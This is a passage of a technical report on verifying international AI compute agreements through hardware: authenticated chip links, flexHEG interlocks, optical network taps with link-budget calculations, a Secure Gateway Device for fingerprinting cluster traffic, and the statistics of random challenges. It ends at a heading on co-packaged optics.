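Using one key per sender suits training, where a chip often sends the same data to many others. A group of 72 accelerators needs 72 keys, compared with 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556 if every pair had its own. But each member holds the keys of all the others that send to it, so an attacker who compromised one chip could read their traffic and forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a summary of what they have sent, which would reveal forged messages but not eavesdropping.

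Encryption also prevents switches from adding up gradients in transit, as they do with InfiniBand's SHARP, because they can't read the encrypted values. To do this on encrypted traffic, the switches would have to become authenticated members of the group, with their own keys and protection against tampering.

Whoever can sign a new list controls the group. The manufacturer is the obvious candidate because it already issues the certificates, but a government might not trust a foreign company with this power. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposed requiring signatures from several parties, and Petrie and Aarne develop the idea into a rule that a change needs approval from any k of n parties. Any n − k + 1 parties can then block a change, so with five parties and k = 4, two could block the replacement of a broken chip.

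Petrie and Aarne would allow different thresholds for different changes, so a repair could need fewer signatures than enlarging the group. A repair would also have to remove the old chip from the list, or every replacement would add a member. The remaining chips need to receive the new list and reject older ones. An operator might not install the new list, so Petrie and Aarne suggest licences that expire and specify the oldest version a chip may use. If a licence lasts three months, the operator can delay a change by up to three months.

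The governing parties also have to agree on which public keys belong to genuine chips, since a false key on the list could admit a device that has none of the safeguards. Petrie and Aarne propose that each party that monitors manufacturing publish its own table of these keys, so that others can compare the tables.

### What current links provide

Network engineers designed existing link protections mainly to keep out intruders and separate customers, with the network's owner in charge. A verifier therefore has to ask who assigns the keys and where the encryption starts and stops.

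InfiniBand's keys are closer to labels than to cryptographic keys. Its central management software gives each port a table of 16-bit partition keys, and each ordinary data packet carries one. The receiving card drops packets whose key doesn't match its table. This limits which ports can communicate, but the keys are sent unencrypted, and anyone who controls the management software can reassign them. The separate keys for memory access and management commands are also sent unencrypted.

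MACsec encrypts Ethernet traffic on a single link. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* describes MACsec's main use as protecting connections from port to port and hop to hop. A leaf switch decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the next link, so the server authenticates only the switch and cannot control where the data goes after that. MACsec is more useful on a direct fibre between two halls, because the next device is the equipment in the other hall.

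PSP, a protocol that Google developed, protects data all the way from one network card to another. The receiving card derives each connection's key from its own device key and information in the packet, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*. It therefore doesn't need to store a key for every connection, which saves memory on cards with many connections. However, the software that sets up a connection determines who receives a key, so PSP limits partners only if the verifier controls that software.

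Ultra Ethernet, a newer standard for AI networks, comes closest to a fixed set of devices. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (2026) defines a security layer with "secure domains" and a procedure for joining them. According to SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks*, each endpoint sits in a network card, belongs to one job and can communicate only with endpoints of the same job. A trusted service in the network creates and ends the jobs, which can include encrypted domains. Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Complete Layer (UET-TSS-IP-369)* describes a circuit design that looks up an incoming packet's domain and marks the packet for dropping if the circuit can't carry out the security check.

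An operator would normally run the service that assigns endpoints to jobs, so a verifier would need to take it over or approve its decisions. Ultra Ethernet uses group keys for efficiency, according to heise online's *This is what the new standard for Ethernet in AI clusters*. If someone extracted a group key from one card, an outside device could use it to join the traffic, so it is important to protect every card.

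NVIDIA has gradually extended encryption to NVLink as part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the server. On Hopper systems with eight GPUs, NVIDIA leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for better performance. Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware for NVLink and support groups of up to eight. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user confirmed that the encryption worked on such a system.

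VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, including all of NVLink. The report repeats NVIDIA's claim and isn't an independent test. The Confidential Computing Summit (2026) programme listed a June talk by NVIDIA on the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single trusted system.

Confidential computing slows GPUs only slightly, at least for inference. When NVIDIA used it to run a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, throughput fell by between 1 and 7.5 percent. The company's headline figure of 98 percent of normal performance describes the better results. Training moves far more data between GPUs, so these results don't show how much training would slow down.

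Confidential computing also restricts which devices a GPU can work with. ACM Queue describes a firewall in Hopper GPUs that blocks other GPUs on NVLink from the protected part of their memory. In the multi-GPU modes, the group consists of the GPUs assigned to one protected virtual machine. But the server's operator and customer choose that group, and they can leave the protection off. A governed chip would need firmware that runs only with the protection on and accepts only a group the verifier has approved. Nertney and Mandakolathur also say the system is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A prover who owns the hardware has years to attempt such attacks, so encrypted NVLink connections would still need a sealed boundary around them.

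| Protection | Where encryption begins and ends | Does it limit partners? |
|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand keys | No encryption | Yes, through labels that the management software assigns |
| MACsec | At the two ends of each link | Only the next device on the link |
| PSP | From network card to network card | Only through the software that hands out keys |
| Ultra Ethernet security | From network card to network card | Yes, to members of the same job or domain |
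| NVLink, eight Hopper GPUs | No encryption between GPUs | To GPUs in the same virtual machine |
| NVLink, Blackwell | From GPU to GPU | To GPUs in the same virtual machine |

### Why the location of the key matters

PSP and Ultra Ethernet both keep their keys in the network card, which is usually separate from the accelerator. In a Vera Rubin tray, for example, the network cards are separate modules. The Broadcom card that Shah presents has a unique identity, attestation and PSP encryption, and connects to the rest of the server through PCIe, the standard slot for expansion cards. In one of the test systems, the card and two GPUs share a PCIe switch.

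The card can therefore prove its own identity but not which chips are connected through it. Its signature would be the same if the operator replaced the governed accelerator with an unregistered one, or if the card passed on data from a dozen other chips. The governed accelerator could also send data through a second, unrestricted card. A verifier who counted authenticated cards could miscount the accelerators and miss connections between them.

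If the key is in the accelerator package, the data is already encrypted when it reaches the card. The card can read the address it needs for delivery but not the contents. Approving a partner then means approving a particular accelerator. Keeping the key there matters even more if the fibre connects directly to the package. But the chip maker has to build in the encryption hardware, so a verifier can't add it to chips already in use.

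For existing hardware, a verifier could seal the network card and the accelerators in the same server case, so that the card's key can represent the whole server. This works only while the seal is intact, and the case may have to be opened, for example when a network card fails. Another approach is to encrypt the PCIe connection inside the server. Blackwell GPUs can do this with a compatible main processor, and in principle a network card and an accelerator could authenticate each other in a similar way.

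Products may need some changes before they can do this at full speed. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocked other companies' devices from the direct access to GPU memory that RDMA depends on. This limitation may not last, since NVIDIA's June talk covered a solution for confidential computing across several servers.

### The flexHEG interlock

A key in the accelerator can restrict which devices the accelerator connects to, but it can't show a verifier what the accelerator is doing. Petrie and Aarne propose a design that could do both, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG). It consists of a processor that checks rules and a sealed enclosure that protects the processor. In the most robust version, the processor, called an interlock, sits on the accelerator's data path, and all data and instructions must pass through a buffer that it can read.

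The interlock could encrypt outgoing data so that only approved partners could read it, stop transfers that exceed a bandwidth limit, and record how data moves between accelerators. It would treat the accelerator as a black box, so the parties wouldn't have to trust or fully understand the chip. The interlock is smaller than an accelerator and its design could be public, so an outside inspector could examine it more easily.

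Petrie and Aarne also describe how interlocks could count the operations in a training run. Each one keeps a log with a separate entry for every accelerator that has contributed to its data, and it attaches this log to whatever it sends. The receiving interlock updates each entry s to the higher of the two values:

new entry(s) = max(own entry(s), received entry(s))

Keeping a separate log entry for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. Separate entries of 2,000 and 1,000 give the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million accelerators would take up only about 30 megabytes.

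An operator could try to reset the count by saving a partly trained model and bringing it back as new data. To prevent this, the interlocks would delay large amounts of incoming data or require the operator to explain them. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay before each restart, Petrie and Aarne estimate that reaching 10²⁷ operations would take at least 30 months.

The cost depends on which data path the interlock protects. Petrie and Aarne assume that AES-GCM takes about 75 operations per byte and compare this with the H100's maximum of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. For NVLink, at 900 gigabytes per second, the share is:

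900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

The same calculation gives about 11 percent for the traffic between the chip and its memory and 0.5 percent for PCIe. These figures are rough, and dedicated circuits might need less. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent ordinarily and 5 percent if regulations required it. Encrypting PCIe falls well within these limits, but encrypting all memory traffic probably doesn't.

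PCIe is also where an interlock would be easiest to add, because the parties could modify or replace the network card. But an interlock there, like a bandwidth cap, would miss the NVLink traffic within a rack. The card could learn more by reading the GPUs' memory, but it would then rely partly on the accelerator's own hardware again. Cloud companies would also have to fit the new card into their existing systems for managing and encrypting networks. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be possible but costly.

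The interlock is still only a design, and there seems to be no public prototype. An early flexHEG prototype measured power use instead. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million to develop, including 10 to 40 person-years for the auditable processor. They hoped for deployment by 2027, which now looks unlikely. They expect accelerators with flexHEG built in to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, which would mean between 2030 and 2034 if manufacturers started in October 2026.

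### Encryption and inspection

Encryption is compatible with bandwidth caps and partner lists, since a verifier can count encrypted bytes and check certificates without reading the data. It becomes a problem when the verifier wants to know what the data is, for example whether a link declared for inference is carrying gradients.

One answer is to keep the session keys. The parties record samples of the encrypted traffic, and the prover later releases the keys for randomly chosen periods so that a trusted facility can decrypt the samples from those periods. Each key is only 32 bytes, but a busy 800 Gb/s link carries about 8.6 petabytes per day, so recording all the traffic would be impractical. Current NVIDIA GPUs destroy their keys when they reset, so their firmware would need to change.

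The prover also has to commit to each key in advance, for instance by giving the verifier a fingerprint of it. AES-GCM alone doesn't guarantee that only one key can open a message, so a dishonest prover might otherwise supply a different key that decrypts the message to harmless-looking data. The verifier has to trust that the committed keys come from the actual devices, and the prover has to trust the people who store the keys and run the facility, because anyone with both the keys and the recordings could read the prover's model weights.

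The parties could also leave the observed links unencrypted. AES-GCM can add authentication tags without encrypting the data, so the chips could still reject unknown devices while a monitor reads the traffic. The prover would then have to trust the monitor and everyone with access to the cable, which is easier inside a guarded hall than on a fibre between cities. The verifier would have to check that the data makes sense, because the prover's software could encrypt it before it reaches the link.

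If the checks run inside the chip, neither party has to expose its traffic. An interlock would examine the data before encryption and release only a signed result, such as the number of operations in a training run. Both parties would depend heavily on one small processor. The verifier has to trust that the prover hasn't altered it, and the prover has to trust that it contains no hidden way to leak data. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design, comparing randomly selected chips with it, and running the same check on processors from three manufacturers and deciding the result by a vote among the processors.

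For an agreement in the next few years, authenticated but unencrypted links inside a guarded hall look like the most practical choice, with encryption on any fibre that leaves the building. This arrangement requires the fewest new chips, but the prover would have to accept a device that can read its most valuable data.

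## Observing the links: optical taps and gateways

Authenticated links control which devices a governed chip exchanges data with, and a bandwidth cap controls how much, but neither shows the verifier what the data is. As Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out, a cap can separate training from inference, but not inference with one model from inference with another, so an operator could run a forbidden model without exceeding the cap. A network tap can provide the missing evidence by copying the traffic on a link, while the original continues to its destination, so that someone can check the copy later.

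*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, describes taps as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The other five are security features inside the chips, sensors for measurements such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Taps are appealing because a verifier can add them to existing data centers and doesn't have to trust the AI chips.

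### From copied traffic to evidence

The copied traffic may contain model weights and customers' data, so the prover won't want to hand it over. Most designs therefore give the verifier only hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a block of data, typically 32 bytes long. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different hash. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long, unpredictable block from its hash, or find another block with the same hash.

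nacicankaya describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The prover declares which code, models and data the cluster is using.
2. The tap copies the traffic, hashes each block, adds the time and signs the result.
3. The verifier stores the signed hashes, and the prover stores the original data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce the data behind them.
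5. The prover loads this data into a secure facility, which checks that it matches the hashes and repeats part of the declared work to see whether it gives the same results.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from June 2026, adds that the facility should report its findings only in a format both sides agreed on in advance. The verifier then learns, for instance, that a record matched its declaration, without learning what a customer asked.

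The hash proves only that the prover hasn't changed the record since it passed through the tap. If the record contains an answer supposedly from a declared model, the verifier still has to run that model to check whether it would have given that answer.

A passive tap is a piece of glass that splits the light in a fibre, sending most of it on to the receiver and a small part to a monitor. It needs no power, adds no delay and can't change the data. An active tap receives every packet and sends it out again, so it can alter the timing and remove suspicious parts of a packet, but the link goes down if the tap fails. nacicankaya prefers active taps for the few slow links to the outside world and passive ones for the fast links inside.

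### How the prover can watch the tap

The prover has good reason to distrust a device that reads its traffic and reports to a rival, since the reports could contain stolen data. Inspecting the device may not rule this out. Cankaya's blog post *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* mentions hardware backdoors that researchers created by changing only the chemical doping of the silicon, which are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. A tap also needs a complex signal processor to turn light into bits. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have not succeeded.

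The proposed solution is to put a passive splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes from the tap to the verifier, so that the prover gets a copy of every bit the verifier receives. The prover has the original data, so it can calculate the hashes independently and compare them with the copy. If the tap sends anything else, the prover will notice and can cut the link. The verifier can then use a processor that the prover doesn't trust, as long as both sides can inspect the splitter, which has no electronics.

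### How much light a link can spare

A splitter takes light away from the working link. Every link has a link budget, the optical power loss in decibels (dB) that it can bear before its receiver fails. Engineers calculate a loss from the fraction of light that remains:

loss in dB = −10 × log₁₀(fraction remaining)

Losses in decibels add up, so the engineer can list every part of the link and take the sum. Consider a 400 Gb/s single-mode link of the type called 400G-DR4, which has a maximum reach of 500 metres. Suppose it runs for 100 metres through two patch panels, so the light passes four connectors. nacicankaya assumes 0.4 dB per kilometre of fibre and 0.35 dB per connector:

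0.1 km × 0.4 + 4 × 0.35 = 0.04 + 1.40 = 1.44 dB

Nearly all of the loss comes from the connectors. The verifier then installs a 90/10 splitter, which leaves 90 percent of the light on the live link, a loss of −10 × log₁₀(0.90) = 0.46 dB. The splitter itself adds up to 0.2 dB, and the two splices that join it to the fibre add 0.05 dB each, for a total of up to 0.76 dB. With a 95/5 splitter, the total is up to 0.22 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.52 dB.

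The Ethernet standards body, IEEE, sets the maximum loss for each type of link. For 400G-DR4 the limit is 2.7 dB, according to nacicankaya, or slightly higher if all the connectors reflect extremely little light. A verifier who doesn't know how much light the connectors reflect should use 2.7 dB.

| Live link, 100 m | No tap | 90/10 splitter | 95/5 splitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre and four connectors | 1.44 dB | 1.44 dB | 1.44 dB |
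| Splitter and splices | – | 0.76 dB | 0.52 dB |
| Total loss | 1.44 dB | 2.20 dB | 1.96 dB |
| Left under the 2.7 dB limit | 1.26 dB | 0.50 dB | 0.74 dB |

Both versions are just within the limit. nacicankaya calls a margin below 1.5 dB marginal and one below 0.5 dB infeasible. At the full 500 metres, the 90/10 splitter would leave only 0.34 dB. Direct cables without patch panels eliminate two connectors, which saves 0.7 dB and raises the margins at 100 metres to 1.20 and 1.44 dB. nacicankaya concludes that single-mode links can tolerate either splitter with either kind of cabling, which looks somewhat optimistic at the stricter limit.

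Received power also varies between links, and lasers weaken with age. nacicankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers, where received power varied widely among modules of the same type and some received very little light. A splitter would make some of these weak links fail. Even a loss of 0.5 dB would noticeably raise the failure rate of a large cluster, and one failing link can slow a whole training job. This favours the 95/5 splitter for the live link.

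### Whether the monitor can read its share

The monitor receives only a small share of the light. Engineers state optical power in dBm, where 0 dBm is one milliwatt and −10 dBm is a tenth of a milliwatt. A typical 400G-DR4 module sends between 0 and +3 dBm on each lane. If a 90/10 splitter sits close to the transmitter, the monitor's 10 percent share is 10 dB weaker than the original signal. Subtracting another 0.3 dB for losses in the splitter and splices leaves between −10.3 and −7.3 dBm. With a 95/5 splitter, the monitor gets between −13.3 and −10.3 dBm. Switching from 90/10 to 95/5 reduces the live link's loss by about a quarter of a decibel but lowers the monitor's power by 3 dB, which is half its light.

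A monitor can use a more sensitive receiver than the one in an ordinary transceiver. The best published sensitivities that nacicankaya found for receivers with ordinary photodiodes, both from laboratory demonstrations, are −9.7 dBm at 56 gigabaud (billion pulses per second) and −4.8 dBm at 112 gigabaud. At two bits per pulse, a 56-gigabaud lane carries about 112 Gb/s, including error correction, and four such lanes make a 400 Gb/s link.

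| Margin at the monitor | 90/10 splitter | 95/5 splitter |
|---|---|---|
| 56 gigabaud, receiver needs −9.7 dBm | −0.6 to +2.4 dB | −3.6 to −0.6 dB |
| 112 gigabaud, receiver needs −4.8 dBm | −5.5 to −2.5 dB | −8.5 to −5.5 dB |

A negative margin means the monitor can't read the signal reliably. At 56 gigabaud, the 90/10 splitter works if the transmitter is reasonably strong, but the 95/5 splitter leaves too little light. nacicankaya gives a slightly better margin range for the 90/10 splitter, −0.3 to +2.7 dB, which seems to leave out splitter and splice losses. At 112 gigabaud, neither splitter works because the receiver needs about three times as much light. nacicankaya links this faster rate to 1.6 Tb/s transceivers and co-packaged optics, so the newest links will be the hardest to tap.

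A monitor can recover the signal with an avalanche photodiode, which multiplies the small current that the light produces and improves sensitivity by 5 to 8 dB. Manufacturers already use these in long-reach 400 Gb/s modules, one of which needs only −12.1 dBm. That sensitivity is enough for a 90/10 splitter at the slower rate, and for a 95/5 splitter if the transmitter is strong. At 112 gigabaud, nacicankaya expects that the monitor will need an optical amplifier, which costs more and adds noise. Nobody has yet shown that the amplified signal stays clean enough, and nacicankaya lists this as an open question.

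### Links that are hard to split

Multimode links, which many clusters use between servers and leaf switches, are much less suitable. Their fibre loses about 3 dB per kilometre, and their budgets are tighter. nacicankaya finds that only a 95/5 splitter fits, and only with direct cabling. The monitor then gets 5 percent of the light, or about −13 dBm if the laser sends 0 dBm. A receiver built to the IEEE standard for one common 400 Gb/s multimode link is expected to need −4.6 dBm. A dedicated receiver might do 1 or 2 dB better, but the shortfall is more than 8 dB. No suitable optical amplifier exists at 850 nanometres, the wavelength of these links.

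The operator could replace the multimode parts with single-mode ones. A packet that passes through several switches has to be tapped on only one link, so the operator can leave the other links as they are. nacicankaya estimates that the single-mode parts would add about 0.1 percent to the cost of a data center if the operator orders them from the start, and about 1 percent if all the transceivers have to be replaced later. The industry is moving to single-mode fibre anyway, so the problem should shrink over time.

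Google's TPU pods are also hard to tap, because they send light in both directions through the same fibre at the same wavelength. A tap would need extra parts to separate the two directions, and each part would lose some light. Google's optical circuit switches already use up much of the link's optical loss budget.

Copper links can't be split passively, so a tap has to read the weakened electrical signal and regenerate it. One option, open only to the maker of the switch chip, is to add an output for copied traffic on the chip, where the data is already in digital form. This would add no delay. The other is to insert a retimer, a chip that cleans up the signal on a cable, with an extra output for the monitor. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds each time the signal passes through one. nacicankaya expects either approach to be costly and to take at least a year before manufacturing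 could begin.

### Where to put the taps

All instructions to a cluster and all results from it have to cross the data-center edge, so a tap there covers the most for the least money. nacicankaya's cost calculation for a 200,000-GPU cluster uses the generous figure of 60 Tb/s mentioned earlier. Each 400 Gb/s of traffic gets one FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can configure after manufacture, and two transceivers:

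150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

That is about 0.01 percent of the $9.3 billion that Colossus 1 cost, according to the research group Epoch AI. Even if the tap cost ten times as much as estimated, it would not be expensive. Reliability matters more than cost. A single 256-GPU unit brings in about $100,000 in revenue per day, by nacicankaya's estimate, so an active tap would need backup hardware.

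A tap on the storage network records which models and datasets the servers load and when they save checkpoints. nacicankaya would hash all of this traffic. Since the average load is 6 percent, as noted earlier, taps built for 12 percent of the installed capacity, about 3 Tb/s per unit, could be enough if the operator avoids using all storage links at full speed at once. The FPGAs would cost $15,000 to $30,000 per unit and the optical receivers another $20,000 to $30,000, for a total of 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the unit's price of about $12 million. Elsewhere in the same note, nacicankaya gives 0.6 to 0.75 percent, which fits only if the operator also has to spend about $40,000 on single-mode transceivers.

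Taps on the scale-out network can catch gradients and other intermediate results. For the links between 256-GPU units, nacicankaya estimates that taps would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2 percent. This includes an optical selector for 256 fibres, but 256 is the number of links. The estimate starts with 8 switches that each have 64 ports of 400 Gb/s, for a total of 204.8 Tb/s, or 256 links carrying 400 Gb/s in each direction. With one fibre per direction, there are 512 fibres to tap. With 400G-DR4 links, which use four fibres per direction, there would be 2,048.

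If every unit in the cluster has taps, the verifier can halve these numbers by tapping only the outgoing fibres, because one unit's incoming traffic is another's outgoing traffic. With DR4 links, that leaves 1,024 fibres. Splitters are cheap, but the selector now has to connect all four fibres of a link at once. Four selectors at $10,000 to $15,000 each would bring the total to roughly $50,000 to $70,000 per unit, or 0.4 to 0.6 percent, which is still affordable but two to three times the published figure.

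| Placement | What the verifier can check | What stays hidden | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center edge | Prompts, answers, commands, files | Computing whose results stay inside | About 0.01% |
| Storage network | Models and data loaded, checkpoints saved | Extra, undeclared use of a declared model | 0.3–0.5%, or up to about 0.8% with new transceivers |
| Scale-out links between units | Samples of gradients and other exchanges | Training inside one unit | 0.2%, or 0.4–0.6% with four fibres per direction |
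| Scale-out links inside a unit | Samples of exchanges among servers or racks | Work within one server or rack | Up to 1.5% |
| Copper scale-up links | Exchanges among chips in one group | Work within one chip | No estimate |

These figures cover only parts, not guards, seals or the facility that checks the data. They also depend on one author's price assumptions, so they suggest only that cost is unlikely to rule out taps.

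The view each placement gives the verifier matters more than its cost, especially in future systems. As copper scale-up groups grow, more work stays within them. nacicankaya warns that NVIDIA's planned NVL576 could train what counts as a frontier model in 2026 without leaving the copper network of one rack. The verifier would then depend on taps at the edge and on the storage network.

Baker and colleagues are less confident in such distant taps, which they think may serve mainly as a supplement to re-running parts of the declared work. In their strongest version, taps record the traffic of every individual chip. But this means modifying NVLink, which is proprietary, or the connection between a chip and its memory, which sits in the same package. The disagreement is partly about what the verifier needs to know. Taps at the edge may be enough if the aim is to stop the results of secret work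 from leaving, but a verifier that has to rule out the work itself needs evidence from inside the cluster.

### Sampling the traffic inside the cluster

The scale-out network carries too much traffic to store in full. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap on a 100 GB/s connection would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. nacicankaya therefore suggests putting splitters on every link between units but recording only one link at a time. The selector receives the split-off light from every link and passes the light from one, chosen at random, to the FPGA. The prover can't tell which link the verifier is recording, so any transfer might end up in the sample.

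Recording one 400 Gb/s link for about 5 percent of the time gives 20 Gb/s, or 0.01 percent of the unit's traffic. Training moves so much data that even this small sample would capture a lot of it. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each pod sends an 810-gigabyte gradient every 6.2 seconds, so the sample would contain an average of 81 megabytes of each gradient. A long training run would repeat this transfer hundreds of thousands of times, giving the sampler another chance to record it each time. The method is much weaker against a short or small transfer, which might happen entirely while the selector is connected to another link.

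A sample is a long series of numbers, so the verifier also needs to know which part of the job it came from. The prover would label every transfer with its job, training step and model layer. The secure facility can then repeat that part of the job and compare the result with the sample, which would not match if the label were false.

Hashes don't work well here because tiny rounding differences can arise when a chip repeats a calculation, and then the hash no longer matches at all. nacicankaya suggests that the taps store the sampled data itself. At 20 Gb/s, that is about 220 terabytes per unit per day. With 28-terabyte drives at €500 each, the price that Cankaya and several co-authors assume in another paper, storing a year of samples would cost about €1.4 million, over a tenth of the price of the unit. The verifier would have to delete most samples soon after checking them, or record far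 less than 0.01 percent.

The selector also absorbs light. The experimental optical switch described earlier, which changed the connections among four servers, lost at least 3.2 dB. That loss would use up even the best margin in the monitor table, so the verifier would probably need a more sensitive receiver or an amplifier. Only the selected link needs one at any moment, which keeps the cost down.

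The hardest problem, even with perfect samples, is confirming from the logs that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else, as Baker and colleagues want the verifier to do. They suggest deriving the expected traffic from the declared code, or reconstructing the code from the traffic, but describe the problem as unsolved. The verifier would also need the keys to any encrypted traffic.

Supplying enough parts for a global agreement would take years. nacicankaya starts from a world stock of AI chips equivalent to 15 million H100s, or about 58,600 units of 256, but lists 390,600 selectors, which matches the 100 million H100-equivalents expected by 2027. A stock of 15 million would need 58,600 selectors. Manufacturers made about 10,000 optical circuit switches in 2023, and one forecast for 2029 is a little over 50,000, so even 58,600 would take more than a year of production at the 2029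 rate. nacicankaya proposes starting with taps at the edge, then adding storage, and finally the scale-out network.

### The Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed design for the edge. Its Secure Gateway Device is an active tap that all traffic between the data center and the outside world must pass through. The device would usually sit just inside the point where the operator decrypts internet traffic, so it can hash readable data. In a large data center, many such devices would share the work.

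Hashing alone would leave a gap, because a prover could hide a message in parts of the traffic that nobody checks afterwards. Packet headers contain some values that the sender can choose freely, and the timing and order of packets can carry information too. The device therefore cleans the traffic as well as recording it. An outgoing packet goes through these steps:

1. **Header cleaning.** The device overwrites the free values in the header, such as the number that identifies a connection, with random ones. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right machine.
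2. **Re-timing.** It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, for example in windows of 10 milliseconds. A chatbot's users would hardly notice, since a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to write one token.
3. **Hashing.** It hashes the contents of a group of packets, without the headers, and sends the hash to the verifier.

Whoever chose the random values in the first step could use them to send hidden messages, so the two sides choose them together. The prover's equipment picks a number p and the verifier's picks v. Each first sends the other a commitment, which fixes its number without revealing it. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them:

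r = p ⊕ v

Neither side can control r, because each must fix its own number before seeing the other's. The devices prepare these values in advance, so packets don't have to wait for them.

Passive splitters let each side check the other's equipment. The verifier and the prover can both check that the cleaned traffic contains the agreed random values. The prover gets a copy of the hashes and controls a small device that sends them on at fixed times, so that the verifier's processor can't signal through their timing. The verifier has another splitter behind that device to check that the prover hasn't changed the hashes. The design doesn't require any processor that both sides trust.

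The prover needs to know exactly which data belongs to each hash. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the model generates a 120-token answer followed by a 70-token answer. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges this hash, the prover has to submit both prompts and both answers.

Hashing more packets together also protects the prover's secrets. If a hash covered only one token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip working for a month could reveal meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this kind of guessing.

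It also saves space. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that writes 200 million tokens per second, one hash per token would take about 200 petabytes per year, while one hash per 100 tokens would take 2 petabytes. The prover would also have to store about 1,260 petabytes of original messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives for these messages would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a cluster. Compression would greatly reduce the storage needed.

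The largest remaining hidden channel is the text of the model's answers. Because of rounding differences, the verifier has to accept small deviations when it repeats an answer, and a prover could encode information in them. Cankaya and colleagues put the worst case at about 40 megabits per second for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This assumes that the prover controls every answer the cluster writes. The remedy is to make inference exactly reproducible, so that the verifier can reject any deviation. Cankaya and colleagues cite DeepSeek's 2026 release of software for this purpose as a sign that it can work at scale.

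The device does little about information going in, because users can write whatever they like in a prompt. It can detect results of secret computing that leave through it, but not the computing directly. All of this assumes that data has no other way out of the building.

### What random challenges can detect

The verifier can't repeat all of the work, but it doesn't have to. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier challenges k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is:

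1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 challenges when 0.1 percent of the records are false:

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.041 ≈ 95.9 percent

This agrees with their figure of 96 percent. The result doesn't depend on the number of records, so a large data center needs no more challenges than a small one. Rarer violations require more challenges. If only 0.01 percent of the records are false, 3,200 challenges have a 27 percent chance of finding one, and the verifier needs about 32,000 to get back to 96 percent.

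The seriousness of a 0.1 percent violation depends on the size of the cluster. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, it could represent the work of 200. At the training rate of the H100s in the previous calculations, 200 GPUs could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, three-quarters of what DeepSeek-V3 required. The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises every false record it picks, and it covers only work that left a record. To find secret work that never crossed a tap, the verifier has to compare the cluster's total computing power with the amount the declared work would use.

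Honest records can also fail the check. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a mismatched hash can result from evasion, a memory error or a fault in the checking software, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. If 0.1 percent of honest records failed for innocent reasons, 3,200 challenges would produce about three false alarms on average, as many mismatches as if the prover had falsified 0.1 percent of its records. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but dismissing them all would give a cheating prover an excuse. The two sides therefore have to measure the normal failure rate before they rely on the system.

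### Designs and working hardware

Many of the components already exist. Suppliers sell passive splitters in large numbers, and Germany's stock exchange uses dozens of FPGA-based devices to record trades with precise timestamps. There, too, some of the people being observed would like to hide what they do. Researchers have also built devices that clean headers at 100 Gb/s.

Fewer people have combined the components for AI. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention prototypes of physical network taps by Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026. The Secure Gateway Device is still a design, which Cankaya and colleagues simulated in software at about 39 Mb/s, roughly one eight-thousandth of the 320 Gb/s they expect from a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. nacicankaya calculated costs and light levels from data sheets and published experiments.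 No one seems to have tested a tapped production cluster.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises the grades in Amodo's status report on verification technology. The algorithms have made significant progress, but Amodo rates physical security, audits and the assurance that taps are correctly installed as not on track. A tap on the wrong fibre, or taps on all but one fibre, would produce valid hashes of incomplete traffic.

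## How co-packaged optics work and where they are in use

The links described so far usually end in pluggable transceivers. Co-packaged optics (CPO) move the conversion between electricity and light into a chip's package. Engineers can put them on scale-out switches, on scale-up switches, or on the accelerator package. The first products put the optics beside the switch chip, not the AI chip. In late 2026, suppliers were shipping CPO on scale-out switches. They had announced products and shown demonstrations for scale-up switches and accelerators.

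### From the switch chip to the fibre

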